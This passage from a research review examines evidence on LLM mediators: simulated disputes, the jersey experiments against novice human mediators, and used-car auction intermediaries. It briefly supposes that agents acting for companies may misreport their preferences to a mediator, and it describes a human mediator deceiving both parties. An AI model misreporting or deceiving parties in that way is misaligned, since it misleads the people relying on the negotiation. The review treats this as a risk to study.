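Satisfaction is particularly hard to judge. Chen and colleagues compared their judge with legal experts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.67 for the risk of litigation, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts' agreement with each other about satisfaction was also low, at 0.34. The finding that accommodating parties reach only superficial agreement depends on the satisfaction scores, so it needs confirmation.

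Wei and colleagues checked their own measure, MAD, by asking eight experienced human mediators whether each dispute had really been resolved. MAD had a correlation of 0.74 with the mediators' verdicts and 0.68 with the LLM judge's. This is a good reason to report MAD, but showing that it predicts the mediators' verdicts better than the LLM judge does would require comparing the judge's verdicts with theirs directly.

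### What the scores leave out

The parties in these studies were LLMs playing people. In Chen and colleagues' study, legal experts compared simulated mediations with other experts' written versions of the same 20 disputes. The evaluators preferred the simulated parties' communication in 50% of cases and the human-written version in 5%. Real disputants may be less articulate and harder to reconcile.

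In real use, disputing LLM agents would act for principals, with limited authority and possibly with reasons to misreport. In these studies, no principal reviewed the deal afterwards. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge, about their own measure, that a speaker that expresses acceptance may only be saving face or avoiding conflict.

The choice of model for the parties had a limited effect in *SoCRATES*. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties, judged the results and was one of the eight mediators, but it finished third, so it gained no obvious advantage from filling all three roles. When Qwen3-235B played the parties in a test with three mediators, the scores shifted, but each mediator kept much the same strengths and weaknesses.

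A more serious limitation is that the consensus score does not measure welfare. The parties in *SoCRATES* have preference weights, but the score counts every issue equally and ignores who concedes. In the running example, consensus on the weekend would rise just as much if A gave it up as if B did, although A giving it up is worth 30 points less in total. A mediator that closes a third of the gap in consensus may have captured none of the joint gains or more than a third of them.

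A test closer to the running example would keep the parties' weights hidden, as in *SoCRATES*, and assign each party a value for every option. Code could then calculate the parties' total score, the lower of their two scores and the share of joint gains they missed, without a judge.

The choice of models also limits what we can learn from these results about mediators today. *SoCRATES* tested the newest models, mostly from early 2026, but its GPT and Gemini mediators were the small, inexpensive GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, not the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and colleagues tested o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two studies from September 2026 used much older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

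Stronger models may do considerably better, especially at tasks such as recognising when a conversation has become a conflict. But model size doesn't reliably predict performance. Qwen3-235B closed nearly twice as much of the gap as Qwen3-30B, while Nemotron 3 120B closed slightly less than the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. Operators should therefore test their chosen model on disputes like those it will mediate, and include runs without a mediator to see whether the parties need one.

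## Measured quality against human mediators

Simulated parties have nothing of their own to win or lose, and their disputes don't show whether an AI mediator does better than a human one. Experiments with people can address both problems, because the participants lose a bonus if they walk away and researchers can give the same dispute to a human mediator.

### The jersey dispute

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compares an LLM mediator with human mediators and with no mediator in a live dispute. The scenario comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of thousands of role-played disputes with participants from over 75 countries. A buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller refuses a refund, believing the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a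 negative review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies.

The 164 human disputants all played the seller. GPT-4o played the buyer because the researchers wanted disputes that needed a mediator, and many human buyers in the original collection had shown no anger. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues, much like the preference weights in the running example. The buyer had fixed weights of 57 for a refund, 16 for the removal of the seller's review, 14 for keeping its own review up and 13 for an apology. On average, sellers gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to having the buyer's review removed.

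These weights allow a trade. If the buyer gets a full refund and removes its review, the two issues are worth 57 points to the buyer and 30 to an average seller, or 87 in total. If the seller pays nothing and the review stays up, they are worth 14 to the buyer and 39 to the seller, or 53 in total.

Some disputes had no mediator, some had a novice recruited online, and the rest had an LLM. The human and LLM mediators worked from nearly the same instructions and could see both sides' weights. In the LLM condition, GPT-5-mini rated the need for an intervention from 1 to 10 after each message, and GPT-5 wrote one if the rating was above 7. Once the buyer and seller had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away. An "opening" in the table is any point where the mediator could have spoken.

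| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in a walk-away | Interventions per dispute | Openings used to suggest a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 55 | 47.3% | 7.1 | 38% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% | – | – |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% | 6.2 | 7% |

The differences in walk-aways could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). With so few disputes, the results are compatible with the LLM lowering the walk-away rate by about 25 percentage points or raising it by 11, compared with no mediator.

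#### Emotion

The LLM mediator had a clearer effect on emotion. GPT-4.1 rated the anger, fear and sadness in the seller's messages directly before and after each intervention. On a scale from 0 to 1, their combined score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the LLM mediator but did not change significantly with human mediators. Because anger may fade by itself after a heated moment, Hale and Gratch also had GPT-5-mini mark where it would have intervened in the unmediated disputes. The score did not fall significantly at those points.

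GPT-4.1's ratings are an imperfect measure of the emotions sellers expressed. When people rated 50 of the messages, their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.58 for anger, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. For anger alone, the difference between the three conditions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The LLM mediator may also have changed what sellers wrote about more than how they felt, since a seller who has just been asked a concrete question about a partial refund is likely to write about the refund.

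#### Joint gains

Hale and Gratch measured how much room for trade each dispute offered on a scale from 0, for parties with the same priorities, to 1, for parties who care about entirely different issues. The running example would rate 0.19, and its buyer paired with a seller who had the average weights would rate about 0.08. As the room for trade grew, the parties' total score rose more with the LLM mediator than with human mediators. This interaction was marginally significant for the total score (p = 0.056), significant for the seller's score alone (p = 0.04), and not significant for the buyer's (p = 0.16).

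Even if the effect is real, the LLM may not have found better trades. A walk-away counted as zero points, so the LLM may have raised the total by getting more agreements when there was more to trade. The analysis also left out the unmediated disputes, so it can't show that an LLM mediator creates more value than no mediator.

The difference in trade suggestions was much larger and highly significant, although an LLM also classified these messages. Both kinds of mediator could see the weights, so better information can't explain the difference. One LLM message offered two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise, and the seller would remove the review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates. The parties had not been given store credit as an issue, so the mediator had added an option, as agent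 A did when it mentioned weekday nights. One of the human mediators only told the parties that both would have to compromise.

### Earlier comparisons with novices

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of GPT-4o with human annotators. It used 50 disputes of four messages each, written for the study, and asked both what a mediator should say next. Raters who did not know the source of each message judged GPT-4o's to be at least as good in 84% of cases and better in 60%. They also compared the types of intervention each had chosen, such as encouraging an exchange of information or suggesting a break. They judged GPT-4o's choice better in 22 disputes, equal in 9 and worse in 19, which makes it at least as good in 62%.

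The human annotators were authors of the paper. Neither they nor the raters had training in mediation, and none was a native English speaker, which may have favoured the LLM's fluent messages. The raters also marked people down for proposing very specific solutions. That may be reasonable in a quarrel between neighbours, but two agents dividing GPU time need a specific proposal, so a mediator designed to please these raters might be less useful to the agents.

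Later work used recorded disputes instead of invented ones. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 1,782 jersey disputes between people, one exchange at a time, and had it rate how much each needed a mediator. GPT-4 wasn't shown the outcome, but its ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 in those that the parties settled. It also gave higher ratings when the disputants later reported more frustration. The researchers then asked 106 people to compare an intervention by the LLM with one by a novice, using 20 of the disputes. Of the 106, 71 preferred the LLM's intervention and 35 preferred the novice's.

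Because the disputants in a recording cannot respond to the mediator, Hale and colleagues staged 98 live disputes between two people, with a third person as a novice mediator. The parties settled 81% of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77% of those in which the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could be due to chance. The mediators had a higher opinion of their help than the disputants did.

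No LLM took part in these live disputes, but the researchers later asked GPT-4o when it would have spoken. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11% failed, compared with 29% in the other half. The relationship between timing and failure was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Failures were significantly less common when novices intervened for the same reasons as GPT-4o. This doesn't show that imitating an LLM would have helped them, because in an easy dispute both the novice and the LLM would probably say little, so their timing would match, and the parties would settle anyway.

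#### Online flame wars

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari et al., 2025) tested 12 models on 737 Reddit threads in which users attacked each other, on subjects from parenting to football. Each model analysed the conflict and wrote a calming message. An LLM judge scored the results against principles that other models had written for each thread and people had checked. The models' averages all fell between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10, a range too narrow to reveal much about which model would be the better mediator.

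The Reddit users never saw the messages, so a small language model wrote their replies. The researchers report that these replies contained less hostile language but were only slightly less argumentative. The comparison with human mediators covered only style and used human messages from another dataset. The LLMs' messages were much longer and harder to read, while the human mediators asked more questions and addressed users more directly as "you". The study therefore doesn't show whether LLMs can settle disputes between people.

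### How good were the human mediators?

All these comparisons use a weak human baseline. In *AI and Mediation*, a March 2026 review of the evidence, McLaughlin reports that no study had compared AI with a trained professional mediator on any task. The human mediators whom the Habermas Machine narrowly outperformed, for example, were not professionals. Bergen and Kraus have since compared their pre-mediation pipeline with professionals, but only in the interviews before a joint session.

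Human mediators also vary widely. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) studied 78,950 negotiations over used cars, handled by 119 employees of American auction houses. When bidding for a car stopped below the seller's secret minimum price, an employee telephoned the seller and the highest bidder in turn, passing offers between them until one side accepted or gave up. Real money was at stake, with an average final price of $5,659.

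59% of the negotiations ended in a sale. A mediator at the 75th percentile was 22% more likely to close a deal than one at the 25th. The auction houses did not assign mediators entirely at random, but the gap remained when Larsen and colleagues controlled for the car, the buyer, the seller and the preceding auction. It was also wider than the gaps they found after randomly reassigning the results among the mediators.

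In the jersey experiment, the parties reached agreement in 53% of disputes with the LLM mediator and 42% with a novice, so agreement was about 25% more likely with the LLM. This advantage, if real, is only about as large as a good used-car mediator's advantage over a weak one. An operator that can hire a good professional may therefore not get better results from an LLM.

The successful used-car mediators got the two sides to agree sooner. They did not keep buyers and sellers talking longer after a disagreement. If anything, their negotiations were slightly more likely to end when an offer failed. They had little effect on prices, so they didn't close more deals by favouring one side. They also increased the total gains from trade, particularly when the seller was a large fleet or leasing company. An LLM mediator that keeps pressing for agreement may therefore be copying a habit that didn't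 make these mediators successful. In *SoCRATES*, the two LLM mediators that spoke most often had the lowest gains.

*Mediation in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2020), an earlier version of the study, linked each additional year of experience to an 8% higher chance of a deal. It also found that offers halfway between the last two, which can reward a party for holding out, were less common with better mediators.

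Some of the professionals' methods would be unacceptable in an AI mediator. One mediator described a case in which the seller asked for $3,200. The mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600, and the buyer refused to pay more than $3,200. The mediator then told each side that the other had accepted its offer, so both felt that they had set the price. If two companies' agents kept logs, the companies could discover such lies by comparing the logs, and would have good reason to stop using the mediator.

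The jersey disputes differ from this market in their participants as well as in the mediators' skill. In the earlier live experiment, participants spent about 20 minutes on the whole task. In both live experiments, they received $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $3, and had no relationship to protect afterwards. Their preferences were also unstable. When Hale and Gratch asked sellers for their weights again after the dispute, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at only 0.58 on average.

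### What may carry over to LLM parties

In the jersey experiment, one disputant was an LLM, but the results on emotion concern only the human seller. The LLM buyer was also not a close substitute for a person. Without a mediator, 54% of disputes with the GPT-4o buyer ended with someone walking away, compared with about one in five in the original collection of disputes between people. None of the experiments with a human baseline had LLM agents on both sides, so any claim about how their results apply to disputes between LLM agents is an inference.

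The ability to suggest trades is the most likely to carry over. LLM parties often misjudge each other's priorities and miss joint gains, and a mediator can propose a package specifying who gets what so that they don't have to find the trade themselves. This reasoning doesn't depend on a party having feelings. But the mediator in the jersey experiment could read both sides' stated weights, whereas a mediator between two companies' agents would have to get them from the parties, which may have reason to misreport them.

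The parties must also recognise when a package is good for them. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of LLMs with 248 pairs of people in the jersey dispute. They gave each LLM a personality and a set of priorities, but the LLMs sometimes bargained in ways that did not match those priorities. An agent that does this may refuse a trade that would benefit its principal. A mediator could respond to a refusal by asking the agent to compare the package with its stated priorities.

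Calming angry parties may do less to produce agreements when the parties are LLMs than when they are people. The LLMs in that study expressed more anger than people did, but their anger seems to have had little to do with whether they walked away. On a measure of anger over the whole conversation, people averaged 0.29, Gemini 2.0 Flash about 0.50 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 0.65. Yet Claude almost never walked away, while Gemini did so in 53% of its disputes.

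Personality also affected people and LLMs differently. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found that people who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, were less likely to accept an offer. None of the three LLMs tested showed this pattern. All three got worse deals when their assigned personality was more agreeable, while no personality trait significantly predicted how well people did. A mediator may therefore help LLM parties more by checking that an agreeable agent isn't conceding too much than by reassuring an anxious one.

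These LLMs were older models instructed to imitate people. An agent dividing GPU time has no reason to act angry unless its principal tells it to. Hostility between LLM parties may still do harm, since every mediator in *SoCRATES* did worse when both parties were easily upset.

A mediator may find it harder to recognise when a dispute between LLMs needs help. GPT-4's ratings tracked human frustration, but anger varied less across LLM disputes than across human ones, so it would be a less useful signal. Repeated demands and refusals may be better warning signs when both parties are agents, and a mediator can detect them without judging emotion.

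Calming could still help when a person has to approve the deal. If A's team lead is angry about losing the engineer last quarter, agent A may accept a proposal that the team lead then rejects. In that case, the mediator should address its explanation to the team lead, and the experiments with human disputants are more relevant.
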